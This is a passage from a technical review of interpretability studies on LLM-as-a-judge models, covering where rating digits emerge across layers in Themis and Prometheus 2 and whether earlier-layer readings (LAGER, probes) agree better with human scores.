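Papers that still give a single layer usually add a confidence interval. Vasava and Jiang give a 95% bootstrap interval of [26, 26] for the crystallisation depth of Themis. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. An interval of zero width doesn't imply perfect precision, because the result can only be a whole number and small variations in the data often leave it unchanged. For example, resampling three runs that all gave 26 can only produce 26 again.

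Resampling individual texts is more informative, but a median can hide a lot of variation. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 texts crystallise at layer 20, 40% at layer 26 and 30% at layer 31. The median is 26, and almost every resample will have the same median, although 60% of the texts crystallise at other layers. The spread across texts therefore has to be reported separately. Vasava and Jiang report this spread for a second set of summaries. In that set, 89 to 100% of the samples fell within one layer of the median, so a mixture like the one in the example is unlikely in their data.

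The interval also doesn't show whether the layer is special. In our softmax example, the token's logit rises steadily, but with a little noise added to the logits, the interval would still be [12, 12], or [2, 2] if we used the shares among the five ratings.

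## When the rating appears in two summary judges

Vasava and Jiang wanted to know whether a judge responds to the specific defect in a summary or just gives a plausible rating. They applied the logit lens to two judges, Themis and Prometheus 2, and then changed the models' activations to see which ones affected the rating. This lets us compare the layer at which a digit becomes visible with the layers that influence which digit it is.

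### One error per summary

They started from more than 35 types of error in earlier benchmarks, merged those that overlapped and dropped those they could not tie to particular tokens. Of the eight types that remained, four damage readability and four damage adequacy, which here means faithfulness to the article. The last column shows the rating that Themis reaches for each type in the lens readings.

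| Error | Invented example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Readability* | | |
| Preposition | "arrived in Monday" | 3 |
| Tense | "the court rules yesterday" | 4 |
| Spelling | "goverment" | 3 |
| Reordering | "He resigned a day later. Police charged the mayor on Monday." | 3 |
| *Adequacy* | | |
| Entity | "Paris" instead of "Rome" | 2 |
| Number or date | "40 people" instead of "14 people" | 3 |
| Coreference | "she" instead of "he" | 3 |
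| Antonym or negation | "rejected" instead of "approved" | 2 |

The clean summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with multi-sentence summaries. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, inserted one error into each summary and listed the tokens it had changed, because patching at an error requires knowing where it is. On every run, the researchers checked about 20 pairs of clean and faulty summaries per error type by hand, and 19 or 20 usually passed.

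Each judge rated both versions of a summary. Using 200 pairs per error type and three random draws gave up to 4,800 pairs per judge. A pair stayed in only if the error moved the expected rating by at least 0.05. Roughly 50 to 70% of the adequacy errors and 25 to 40% of the readability errors passed this filter. The pooled CNN/DailyMail results for Themis come from 1,361 pairs, or 28% of the total.

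A threshold of 0.05 is low. A summary whose expected rating falls from 3.90 to 3.85 passes the filter, even though the judge would probably print "4" both times. Elsewhere in the paper, Vasava and Jiang say the filter keeps only pairs whose rating changes, which sounds stricter. The threshold also applies to changes in either direction, so an error that raised the rating would pass too.

### What the lens shows

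In Themis, the five digits together have almost no probability until about layer 22 (of 32, numbered from 0). Their probability then climbs steeply, rising fastest at layer 26 for all eight error types. Prometheus follows the same pattern, but the fastest rise is at layer 25, again for every type.

The final top digit does depend on the error. Themis is harshest on wrong names and reversed meanings and mildest on wrong tenses. Prometheus gives those first two errors a 1 and most others a 4. Themis gives most of the others a 3, so Prometheus is harsher only on wrong names and reversed meanings, although Vasava and Jiang call it the more punitive judge. It is unclear whether either ranking is sensible, because nobody collected human ratings of how serious the errors are.

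The two judges also differ in how much probability they assign to the rating for the faulty summary. In Themis, this probability climbs steadily to about 1.0 at the last layer. In Prometheus, it peaks at about 0.5 around layer 30 and then falls. Prometheus also assigns noticeable probability to "5" before the steep rise, and some of it remains through the last layer.

The early "5" could be a default that has little to do with the summary. If so, the judge probably did not learn it from seeing too many 5s. Kim and colleagues used 100,000 examples, 20,000 for each score, to train the version of Prometheus 2 that scores single answers. The five worked examples in Vasava and Jiang's prompt also include each rating once, and the last one is a 3, so Prometheus is not copying the most recent rating. Language models show similar defaults on other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta,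 Yeung and colleagues, 2025), the model Pythia-6.9B labeled the sentiment of texts as positive or negative, and on average its intermediate readings favored "positive" right up to the last layer.

But the "5" could also be a real assessment. Each faulty summary has only one inserted error, so most of what the judge reads may well deserve a high rating, and the error may affect the reading only later. Giving Prometheus summaries that are bad throughout would test this, because the early lean toward "5" would appear for them only if it were a habit.

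### What changing the activations shows

The lens only reads hidden states, so Vasava and Jiang also ran three kinds of interventions. The table compares where the interventions had their clearest effects with the layer identified with the lens.

| | Themis | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs at the wrong token | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Densest band of influential attention heads | 10–11 | 10–15 |
| Attention at the rating position | 13–15 | 14–17, 19–21, 29–30 |
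| Steepest rise in the lens reading | 26 | 25 |
| Effect of the last MLP, in layer 31 | positive | negative |

Vasava and Jiang copied activations from the clean run into the faulty run (patching), at the first changed token and the five positions after it, and measured how much of the change in expected rating this reversed. Almost all the effect of the MLPs came from the changed token, in layers 0 to 5. The effect of attention depended on the error. For a wrong preposition, it extended to the next two or three tokens in layers 0 to 10, as we would expect if the judge were checking the grammar around the word. For wrong names and numbers, it stayed at the changed token, in the middle layers. The researchers interpret this as the judge looking up the fact in the article, but patching can only show that activations at some place affect the rating, not that the judge is using them to look something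 up.

Some of these results also rest on little data. Most error types have 400 to 500 samples for each combination of layer and position, but spelling errors in Themis have as few as about 20, because a misspelling often splits into a different number of tokens than the correct word. The effects for adequacy and readability errors differ in size by about a factor of ten, and the heatmaps use separate color scales for the two groups, so bands that look equally strong may not be.

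The researchers patched the rating position by copying the output of one attention block or one MLP at a time, and measured the effect with a difference in logits. Suppose the clean summary gets a 4 and the faulty one a 2. The logit of "4" minus the logit of "2" might be 3 in the clean run and −1 in the faulty run. A patch that raises the faulty run's difference from −1 to 0 has an effect of 0.25, and one that lowers it to −1.4 has an effect of −0.10.

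In Themis, attention at the rating position matters mainly in layers 13 to 15, where it seems to bring in information about the error. The MLPs at that position have little effect before layer 15, averaging 0.010. From layer 15 on, they average 0.151, with the strongest effects in layers 17, 18, 25 to 27, and 31. Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judge works in two stages, in which attention below layer 15 compares the summary with the article and sends the result to the rating position, and the MLPs above layer 15 then turn that result into a digit.

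These effects overlap, so they can't be read as shares of a total. Seventeen layers with an average effect of 0.151 add up to more than 2.5, while a patch that completely restores the clean rating has an effect of 1. The overlap arises because the clean run's MLP output at layer 27 already depends on what attention brought in at layers 13 to 15, so copying that output also copies that information. A large effect at layer 27 shows that the MLP passes on the difference between the two summaries, but the judge may have detected the error much earlier.

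Prometheus fits the two-stage description less well, since attention at its rating position still matters in layers 29 and 30. Its last MLP also has a strongly negative effect, meaning that copying this MLP's output from the clean run into the faulty run moves the logits further from the clean rating. No later layer can reverse this, since only the final normalisation and unembedding follow. The MLP appears to partly cancel the difference between clean and faulty summaries built up by earlier layers. The fall in the lens curve after layer 30 also suggests this, although the curve follows the rating of a faulty summary and the patch measures the difference between two summaries.

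**Removing attention heads.** Each attention block has 32 heads that work in parallel, for a total of 1,024 per judge. Vasava and Jiang zeroed the output of one head at a time during the faulty run and counted a head as influential if removing it had an effect above a threshold. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contain 30.2% of the influential heads, 4.8 times the share expected if these heads were spread evenly across layers. Removing some of them moved the rating toward the clean one, and removing others moved it further away. In Prometheus, the influential heads are concentrated in a wider band, with 39.9% in layers 10 to 15, or 2.1 times the even share.

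About 70% of the influential heads in Themis and 60% in Prometheus are outside this narrow band of layers, so the paper's conclusion that the band "implements the rating verdict" is too strong. These percentages count every head above the threshold equally, though, and many of the heads outside the band may have only weak effects, as the heatmaps for Themis suggest. Also, a head can be necessary for a verdict without producing it. If a head carries the names in the article to a later position, removing it will change the rating of a summary with a wrong name, even if the comparison happens somewhere else.

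### The same layers on shorter summaries

Vasava and Jiang repeated the lens readings and the patching on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that paraphrase more freely than those in CNN/DailyMail. The steepest rise stayed at layer 26 in Themis (2,242 pairs) and layer 25 in Prometheus (2,829 pairs). The last MLP again had opposite effects, between 0.26 and 0.50 in Themis and between −0.07 and −0.15 in Prometheus.

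Attention at the rating position still peaked at layer 13 in Themis, but in Prometheus the peak moved from layer 15 to layer 16. In Prometheus, the average effect of the MLPs was slightly negative below layer 15 for every error type and about 0.09 from layer 15 on.

The replication makes it unlikely that the crystallisation depth depends on the length or style of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. It is weaker evidence about what happens at that depth, because the judges received the same prompts as before and had to choose from the same five digits.

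### What "crystallises" can mean

Vasava and Jiang write that heads in layers 10 and 11 of Themis implement the verdict, that the decision "crystallizes" at layer 26, and that Themis commits to its rating at layer 31. These layers are up to 21 apart, so the three verbs can't all describe the same event.

The hidden state at the rating position may already contain much of what determines the digit before the rating appears in the lens at layer 26. Information about the error reaches that position around layers 13 to 15, but for roughly the next ten layers the lens gives all five digits almost no probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind in Olmo 7B Instruct. Patching the hidden state after layer 24 was enough to change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but the logit of the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. They suggest that a model may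 need a couple of layers to turn information in a hidden state into higher scores for particular tokens.

The gap could be larger in Themis, but we can't tell from these experiments. Vasava and Jiang patched the outputs of separate attention blocks and MLPs, which leaves the rest of the hidden state as it was in the faulty run. Replacing the whole state at the rating position, one layer at a time, would show from which layer onward the patch restores the clean rating. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that such a patch first flips the verdict at a median depth of 58% across 41 judges, or around layer 18 in a 32-layer model.

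A more modest description than "crystallises" would be that the unembedding starts to assign the hidden state to a digit around layer 26. The judge may have assessed the summary well before then, and later layers can still strengthen or weaken the rating. In Prometheus, the probability of the leading rating is still changing after layer 30, and in Themis, the last MLP has the largest effect of all the MLPs at the rating position.

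### A decision or a change of format

Vasava and Jiang treat it as important that the depth is the same for every error type. But their curves mostly follow the rating-token mass, which could rise at the same layer each time because every prompt for Themis ends with "The rating is" and every valid answer is one of the same five tokens. If some layers only prepare the model to print a digit, they would do so at the same depth whether the summary had a misspelling, a wrong name or no errors.

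We would expect a step that evaluates the error to vary more between error types. To notice a wrong name, the judge has to find the right one in the article, but it can spot most spelling mistakes without the article. The results of patching at the error differ in this way between error types, but the crystallisation depth does not.

This doesn't prove that layer 26 only handles the format, because a model's preference among answers can also form at a fixed depth. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and ranked only the four answer letters. Raising all four letters' logits equally doesn't change their ranking, so this method measures preference rather than readiness to print a letter. In each of four models, the letter the model finally chose rose most sharply in the ranking at nearly the same layer for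 all four sets of questions.

One of the four models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model Themis is built on. Its sharpest change came at layer 18 of 32 on three sets of questions and at layer 23 on the hardest set, SuperGPQA. On common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 24%, about chance, to 63% at layer 18 and 80% at the output. Each result comes from only 100 questions, and choosing a letter is a different task from rating a summary. Still, if Themis behaves similarly, its preference among the digits could form several layers before their probability becomes visible on a plot.

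Other evidence suggests that a model prepares to give a valid kind of answer much earlier than layer 26. Gupta and colleagues studied four models, including Llama-3-8B, the base model of Themis, on questions with a fixed set of answers. They used the tuned lens, which corrects the reading at each layer. The valid answers usually reached the top of the vocabulary ranking within the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them later. This is compatible with the near-zero curves in Themis, because a digit can outrank almost every other token and still have little probability, and because the two lenses can give different readings of the same state. The digits may therefore move up in the ranking first and gain most of the probability only later.

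Gupta and colleagues confirmed this order without the logit lens. They copied a hidden state from a run in which Pythia-6.9B was labelling the sentiment of a text into a run in which it was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they did it in a layer after a transition in the middle layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

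The same experiment could be run on a judge by copying the state at the rating position from a prompt that asks for a yes or no into a prompt that asks for a digit. The first layer at which the copied state makes the judge answer "yes" or "no" would show where the state has fixed the format of the answer. If this happens around layer 15, the rise at layer 26 must involve something else. Feldhus and colleagues have evidence that judges evaluate a text in their late-middle layers and turn the evaluation into a digit in a separate step.

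A check that needs even less compute is to plot the expected rating of the clean and the faulty summaries from the states that Vasava and Jiang have already decoded. If the two curves separate at layer 16, layer 26 is mainly where the digits become probable, whereas curves that separate only around layer 26 would support their claim. A third option is to ask Themis for a digit unrelated to quality, such as the number of people named in the summary, and see whether the digits again become more probable at layer 26.

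### Missed errors and untested prompts

The filter removes most of the summaries whose errors the judge did not notice. Patching needs this filter because it measures the effect as a fraction of the change in rating, and dividing by a change close to zero gives meaningless numbers. Vasava and Jiang conclude, in answer to their original question, that the judges follow a structured procedure instead of a shortcut, but the filter means they have tested this only on errors that changed the rating.

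For readability errors, 60 to 75% of the pairs did not pass the filter. We don't know which step is responsible. The early MLPs might not detect the misspelling, attention might not move information about it to the rating position, or the judge might detect it but treat it as unimportant. Vasava and Jiang acknowledge that these missed errors could be informative and leave them to future work. The lens also works on pairs whose final ratings match, so it could at least show whether the intermediate readings differ between the clean and faulty versions.

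The study also covers only two judges, with one prompt each. Only the Prometheus prompt contained worked examples, which may have taught the model the answer format and so made the digits rise one layer earlier. The difference could equally come from the base model or the training. Testing Themis with the same five examples would help separate these explanations.

Vasava and Jiang note that the logit lens can underestimate the probability of the eventual rating if earlier layers represent it differently from the last one, and they treat the probabilities before the steep rise as qualitative. The flat curves up to layer 22 therefore can't show that the rating is absent from those layers.

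### What judge training seems to change

To find out what Themis learned from its training as a judge, Vasava and Jiang ran the same tests on Llama-3-8B, the model it started from. Attention at the rating position again peaked around layer 13. The digits again rose steeply at a single late layer, but this was layer 28, two layers later than in Themis (95% interval [28, 28], from 1,927 pairs).

The MLPs at the rating position also differed. The table shows their average effects, with dashes for spelling errors in the base model because no usable samples remained.

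| Error | Themis, below layer 15 | Base model, below layer 15 | Themis, layer 15 and above | Base model, layer 15 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| Number or date | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.126 |
| Coreference | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.121 |
| Antonym or negation | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.129 |
| Preposition | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.176 | 0.136 |
| Tense | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.137 |
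| Reordering | 0.007 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Spelling | 0.010 | – | 0.165 | – |
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.131 |

Vasava and Jiang infer that judge training modified a rating procedure that the base model already had. In their view, training suppressed the MLPs below layer 15 at the rating position, which separates the two stages more clearly, and moved the crystallisation depth forward by two layers. They add that the effects of the upper MLPs are about equally large in both models, so the architecture must determine the size of these effects.

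The last claim seems to rest on a mistake. In the comparison with the base model, the paper gives the average for Themis as 0.125, close to the base model's 0.131. But 0.125 is the value for entity errors alone, and the average in the main results is 0.151. With the correct average, the effects of the upper MLPs are about 15% larger in Themis than in the base model. The effects are almost equal for entity, antonym and reordering errors, but 13 to 31% larger in Themis for the other four types that we can compare. Training may therefore have strengthened the upper MLPs too.

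The difference below layer 15 is more convincing, since the base model has the larger effect for all seven error types. But the base model's values are noisy. For reordering, the effect is 0.068 with a standard error of 0.027 over three random draws. The filter also ran separately for each model and kept only summaries whose errors changed that model's rating, so the base model and Themis may have been measured on different summaries. Comparing them only on pairs that passed the filter for both would remove this problem.

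The published counts do not show that Themis is more sensitive to errors than the base model. Vasava and Jiang report that the base model changed its rating on about 39% of pairs and that Themis did so on a much higher share. Yet 1,927 pairs remained after filtering for the base model and only 1,361 for Themis. Other filters may have removed more of the pairs for Themis.

Even if both changes are real, they may have little to do with learning to judge. Hu and colleagues trained Themis for three passes over examples that each end in a rating, then on 10,000 pairs of better and worse evaluations. That much training may simply make a model ready to print a digit at an earlier layer, which would reduce the crystallisation depth without changing how the model assesses summaries. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned two models on 8,000 to 10,000 multiple-choice questions per dataset,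 accuracy improved but the layer at which the ranking of the answers changed most stayed the same. Their training was much lighter and started from models that already followed instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Vasava and Jiang also suggest that changing a base model in just these two places might make it behave like a judge without full training, but they have not tried this. One could start by weakening the MLPs below layer 15 at the rating position of Llama-3-8B and checking whether its ratings move closer to Themis's.

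The comparison also lacks a more basic control, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The base model was trained only to predict text, while Themis has also learned to follow instructions and to rate texts. The instruction-tuned version has had general instruction training but no specific training in rating, so running the lens on it would help separate the effects of the two. If its digits also rise most steeply at layer 26, ordinary instruction training is enough to explain the two-layer shift.

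## Whether earlier layers rate more like humans

Vasava and Jiang had no human ratings of their faulty summaries, so their curves show when a digit appears but not whether it is a good rating. Lai and colleagues took a lens reading from every layer of a judge and compared the readings with human scores for the same texts. They found that readings from some earlier layers match the human scores better than those from the last layer, and based a scoring method, LAGER, on this result.

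### Agreement layer by layer

The texts are model responses from three benchmarks, all with human scores from 1 to 5. FLASK has 2,001 entries and 12 criteria, such as factuality and conciseness. HelpSteer pairs each response with five criteria, and Lai and colleagues used 2,000 of these pairs. BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks. The judge's prompt includes the name of the criterion, the meaning of each score and an instruction to answer with "Score:" followed by a number.

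Lai and colleagues measure agreement mainly with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the judge ranks the responses in the same order as people do, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A judge that rates every response one point higher than people do can still reach 1.

They plot this correlation against the layer for two 32-layer models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the expected rating on FLASK and HelpSteer, the correlation is low or negative in the bottom layers, highest at about layers 20 to 30, and lower again at the top layer. With the most probable rating, at least one intermediate layer also has a higher correlation than the last layer on each of the three benchmarks. Some layers are missing from these plots because they gave every response the same rating, which makes the correlation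 undefined.

In Themis, a relative of this Llama model, the digits have almost no probability until about layer 22. Agreement with human ratings is already good from about layer 20, which suggests that a preference among the digits forms before they become probable. This is only a hint, because the two models' prompts and training differ and the range of layers is approximate.

Lai and colleagues think the last layer's ratings match human ratings less closely because that layer is geared towards predicting the next token and loses fine-grained information about quality. They also found that hidden states in the middle-to-upper layers point in similar directions, while the last layer's state points in a different direction from those just before it. This is compatible with their explanation, but a state can change direction without losing information.

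### How LAGER combines the layers

The best layer varies between models and benchmarks, so LAGER uses all of them. With $z_{\ell,r}$ for the logit of rating $r$ after layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ for the weight of that layer, it computes

$$z_r = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_{\ell,r}, \qquad P(r) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad E = \sum_r r\,P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the conditional rating distribution of the combined logits, and the score is the expected rating $E$. A 32-layer model has 33 weights, including one for the embedding, which can only shift the ratings' logits by fixed amounts.

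The untrained version gives every layer the same weight. The trained version learns the weights from 1,000 HelpSteer examples outside the test set, while the model stays unchanged. Training minimises a mix of the cross-entropy, which is large when the human score gets a low probability, and the squared gap between the expected rating and the human score. (The paper calls the second term mean absolute error, but its formula squares the gap.) Each model gets one set of weights for all benchmarks.

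It is unclear whether LAGER applies the final normalisation to the earlier states. The paper's formulas omit it even for the last layer, where Llama and Mistral models do apply it, so the symbol for the unembedding may include it. The paper argues for keeping the differences in scale, but it tests this by averaging each layer's softmax probabilities instead of its logits. Softmax is a different kind of normalisation, so the argument doesn't settle whether the final normalisation was applied.

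If LAGER skips the final normalisation, layers whose hidden states have larger norms contribute more to the sum, even when all layers have equal weights. If the software normalises only the last state, that layer's logits will also be on a different scale from the others.

### Averaging over ratings and averaging over layers

LAGER replaces the most probable digit, which an ordinary rating uses, with an average over the digits, and it adds the earlier layers. The table shows the effect of each change separately, using the paper's average Spearman correlations over the three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning.

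| Judge | Most probable rating | Expected rating, last layer | All layers, untrained | All layers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

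For InternLM3-8B, the expected rating from the last layer alone adds 0.051. Averaging the layers with equal weights then loses 0.032, while trained weights gain 0.033 over the last layer. For Mistral-Small-24B, the expected rating adds 0.032 and trained layer weights add another 0.010. In both models, most of the improvement comes from using the expected rating.

The other models do not all follow this pattern. In Llama-3.3-70B, the expected rating is worse than the most probable one, and the layers add 0.075. Over all six models, the expected rating adds 0.023 on average and the trained layers add 0.047. (The abstract's "up to 7.5%" is a difference of 0.075 in correlation.)

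The trained weights have an advantage over the plain expected rating because they are fitted to 1,000 human scores. Training adds at most 0.003 to the untrained average for four of the models, so the advantage hardly matters there, but it adds 0.065 for InternLM3-8B and 0.022 for Qwen-2.5-14B. A fairer baseline for these two would use the same human scores to fit a small correction to the last layer alone, such as one offset per rating.

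On another task, the earlier layers added very little. Lai and colleagues had three judges rate the intensity of characters' emotions in 430 items from EQ-Bench, on a scale from 1 to 9. For Llama-3.1-8B, using the expected rating raised the correlation with the reference scores from 0.478 to 0.652, and using the trained layers as well raised it to 0.657. The layers added 0.017 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for Qwen-2.5-14B.

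They also used Llama-3.1-8B's scores to pick the best 10% of 52,000 training examples, and fine-tuned a model on each selection. The fine-tuned model's win rate against GPT-4 was 9.42% when the examples were picked by the most probable rating, 11.50% with the expected rating and 12.65% with trained LAGER. Picking the longest responses gave 11.82%. The test had 805 questions, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance.

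### Other reasons for the drop at the last layer

The last layer's reading could rank responses differently from people even if the layer lost no information. The expected rating depends on how sharp the distribution is, and later layers may simply increase all the differences between the digits' logits. In this invented example, a later layer doubles every logit:

| | Share of "2" | Share of "3" | Share of "4" | Share of "5" | Expected rating |
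|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, before | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 3.70 |
| Response B, before | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Response A, after | 0 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 3.45 |
| Response B, after | 0.105 | 0.237 | 0.658 | 0 | 3.55 |

Response A scores well above B at the earlier layer but below it at the later one. Within each response, the ratings stay in the same order, and halving the later layer's logits would restore the original distributions. If people prefer A, the later layer agrees with them less, even though it contains the same information.

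Averaging over layers can flatten the combined distribution over ratings, because in some layers the logits hardly differ between ratings. Part of LAGER's gain may therefore come from flattening the last layer's distribution, which does not require information from earlier layers.

Lai and colleagues' comparison of LAGER's components fits this explanation for Mistral-7B. When they used the expected rating, the untrained layer average raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.239 to 0.338 on FLASK and from 0.296 to 0.401 on HelpSteer. When they used the most probable rating, the correlation barely changed (0.266 to 0.265 and 0.267 to 0.264). We would expect this if the average mostly flattened the distribution, since flattening doesn't change which rating is most probable. But the earlier layers could also contain information about quality that is too weak to change the top rating.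 One could test between these explanations by dividing the last layer's logits by a constant, such as 2 or 5, and checking whether its expected rating then agrees with people as well as LAGER does.

Sharpness cannot explain why the most probable rating also agreed better with people at some intermediate layers. Part of the reason may be that picking the best of some 30 layers favours those that scored well by chance. For about 2,000 responses, the sampling error of a correlation is roughly 0.02. If 11 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would exceed the average by about 0.035. The actual effect of chance is probably smaller because neighbouring layers share most of their content.

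Luck in picking the best layer cannot account for gains of 0.10 in Mistral-7B, and it cannot affect the untrained average, which does not choose a layer. This luck does make the exact location of the peak uncertain. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings, reduces the problem by using cross-validation to choose the layer on different texts from those used for testing. Probes on Qwen3-32B reached a mean pairwise accuracy of 78.1% this way, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or an unoptimised GPT-5.4 judge. Hidden states therefore contain useful information about quality even when the layer is not picked after the fact. However, probes can find information that the logit lens misses.

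The last layers may well discard some information about quality, as Lai and colleagues suggest. But their results could also reflect a change in sharpness, and the missing detail about normalisation makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

### Rating after written reasoning

Lai and colleagues also had each judge write feedback before its score. They then read the layers at the position just before the score. The table gives the average correlations over the three benchmarks, calculated from their results. "Direct" means the judge gives only a score.

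| Judge | Most probable, direct | Most probable, reasoned | Expected, direct | Expected, reasoned | Trained layers, direct | Trained layers, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.224 | 0.304 | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.327 | 0.446 | 0.401 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.395 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.484 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.488 | 0.541 | 0.523 |
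| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.535 | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.504 | 0.533 | 0.479 | 0.511 | 0.572 | 0.567 |

Reasoning improves the most probable rating in four of the six models and hardly changes it in the other two. It improves the expected rating in three and worsens it in three. With trained LAGER, all six models rate better on average without reasoning, but four of them still do better with reasoning on HelpSteer, so the advantage of direct scoring depends on the benchmark.

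The earlier layers also add less when the judge reasons before scoring. On average, trained LAGER improves on the last layer's expected rating by 0.067 when the judge scores directly and by 0.027 when it reasons first. The smaller gain makes sense if the score mostly follows from the written feedback. Lai and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes judges overconfident and draws their attention away from the text under evaluation. Wang and colleagues measured narrower distributions after reasoning, which fits the suggestion of overconfidence.

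These results come from lens readings of judges that reason before they rate, but LAGER merges the layers into one score. The results therefore do not show whether the rating appears at an earlier layer when the judge has already written its feedback. Testing this would require separate layer curves for scores given with and without reasoning first.

Reading the layers does not replace training a judge either. Prometheus 2, which has the same architecture as Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged 0.431 when it wrote feedback first. Mistral-7B-Instruct with trained layer weights averaged 0.336 under the same condition.

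### Probes and other ratings from inside the judge

Girrbach and colleagues compared three ways to get a score from a judge's internal signals: the expected rating, the probability of "yes" when asked whether a response is good, and linear probes at the rating position. They wanted finer scores because judges tend to rate almost everything highly. Qwen2.5-70B gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that people or GPT-4 had rejected. On a 5-point scale, Llama-70B rated the preferred response strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, but equal or higher in 92.6%.

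The expected rating and the "yes" probability matched or beat the printed 10-point rating at picking the preferred response, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The expected rating and the printed 10-point rating correlated best with ratings of single responses, with Pearson correlations averaging near 0.6 for the strongest judges. (Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line.) The "yes" probability did much worse because it was usually close to 0 or 1, so it hardly distinguished between good responses.

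These two scores use only the last layer, so they are evidence for averaging over ratings but not for using earlier layers. The probes recovered useful information from Qwen3-14B and Prometheus when the output probabilities were poorly calibrated. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, while the logit lens and LAGER can use only the directions of the rating tokens.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a similar result for small models. On mathematics and science questions, probes on the models' hidden states clearly beat the models' own prompted scores and came close to large judges. The lens recovered much less from the smallest model that Lai and colleagues tested, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. On BiGGen Bench, LAGER raised that model's correlation from −0.4 to 0.1, which is still very low. The tasks differ too much to tell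 whether a probe would have done better there.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage from reading the internal states on two benchmarks where judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. Their explanation is that reading internal states helps mainly when surface features such as length or position skew the judge's output, which is less likely when it scores a single answer against a rubric. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Lai and colleagues' gains are also for single answers. Averaging over layers also fails on pairs where the worse answer looks better, with an accuracy of 0.461.

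### What agreement with people shows about the judge

A layer's reading can correlate with human ratings even if it contains no assessment of the response. In HelpSteer, people scored each response on five criteria, including coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge's prompt names one criterion at a time. If people usually gave high scores for coherence and low ones for complexity, a reading that reflected only the named criterion would correlate with their scores. Calculating the correlation separately for each criterion would rule this out. Response length needs a similar check, because people's scores may depend on it and it is close to what the verbosity criterion measures.

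People disagree about the same text, so there is no single human score to match. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tries to match the whole distribution of individual human ratings by adding a learned correction to a frozen judge at one layer. The correction improved agreement with people across several families of judges. But it changes how the judge rates, so its success does not show that the unmodified judge had a better rating at that layer.

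These correlations also don't show how closely a layer's reading matches the judge's own output. Suppose one reading correlates with human scores at 0.338 and the final expected rating correlates with them at 0.239, the values for Mistral-7B on FLASK with and without the earlier layers. The correlation between the two readings could then mathematically be anything from −0.83 to 0.99, so the first reading could rank the responses almost exactly as the judge does, or nearly in reverse. Studying how the judge reaches its rating requires comparing each layer's reading with the judge's final rating.

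## Why the lens can misread earlier layers

When a middle layer's reading differs from the judge's final rating, later layers may have changed the rating, or the lens may have misread the layer. Training fits the unembedding only to the states after the last layer, so the lens can miss a rating an earlier state contains, or show one that isn't there.

### Rotations and constant offsets

The toy model with two-entry hidden states can show both errors. The first entry of its hidden state favors "2" and the second favors "4", so the lens decoded the state (1, 3) as "4". Now suppose the middle layers store this state rotated a quarter turn clockwise, as (3, −1). The lens would show "2" at those layers, even though later layers rotate the state back to (1, 3), which decodes to "4".

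The middle layers might instead add (3, 0) to the state for every text, and later layers might subtract it. The lens would then decode (4, 3) and also favor "2".

| What the middle layers store | State | Probability of "2" | Probability of "4" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original state | (1, 3) | 11% | 63% | 26% |
| The state after a quarter turn | (3, −1) | 84% | 2% | 14% |
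| The state plus a constant | (4, 3) | 43% | 24% | 32% |

In a judge, a constant would push the reading toward the same digit for good and bad summaries. A rotation in thousands of dimensions will usually move the rating to a direction that resembles no digit, so all five digits stay near zero. Such a rotation could explain the flat curves in Themis up to about layer 22.

### Bias in the logit lens

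Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that the lens misreads real models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available language models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just read. On a prompt ending in "The rating is", a lens with this fault would show "is" through most of the model. On a prompt ending in "on a scale from 1 to 5", it would show "5", which would look like a confident early rating.

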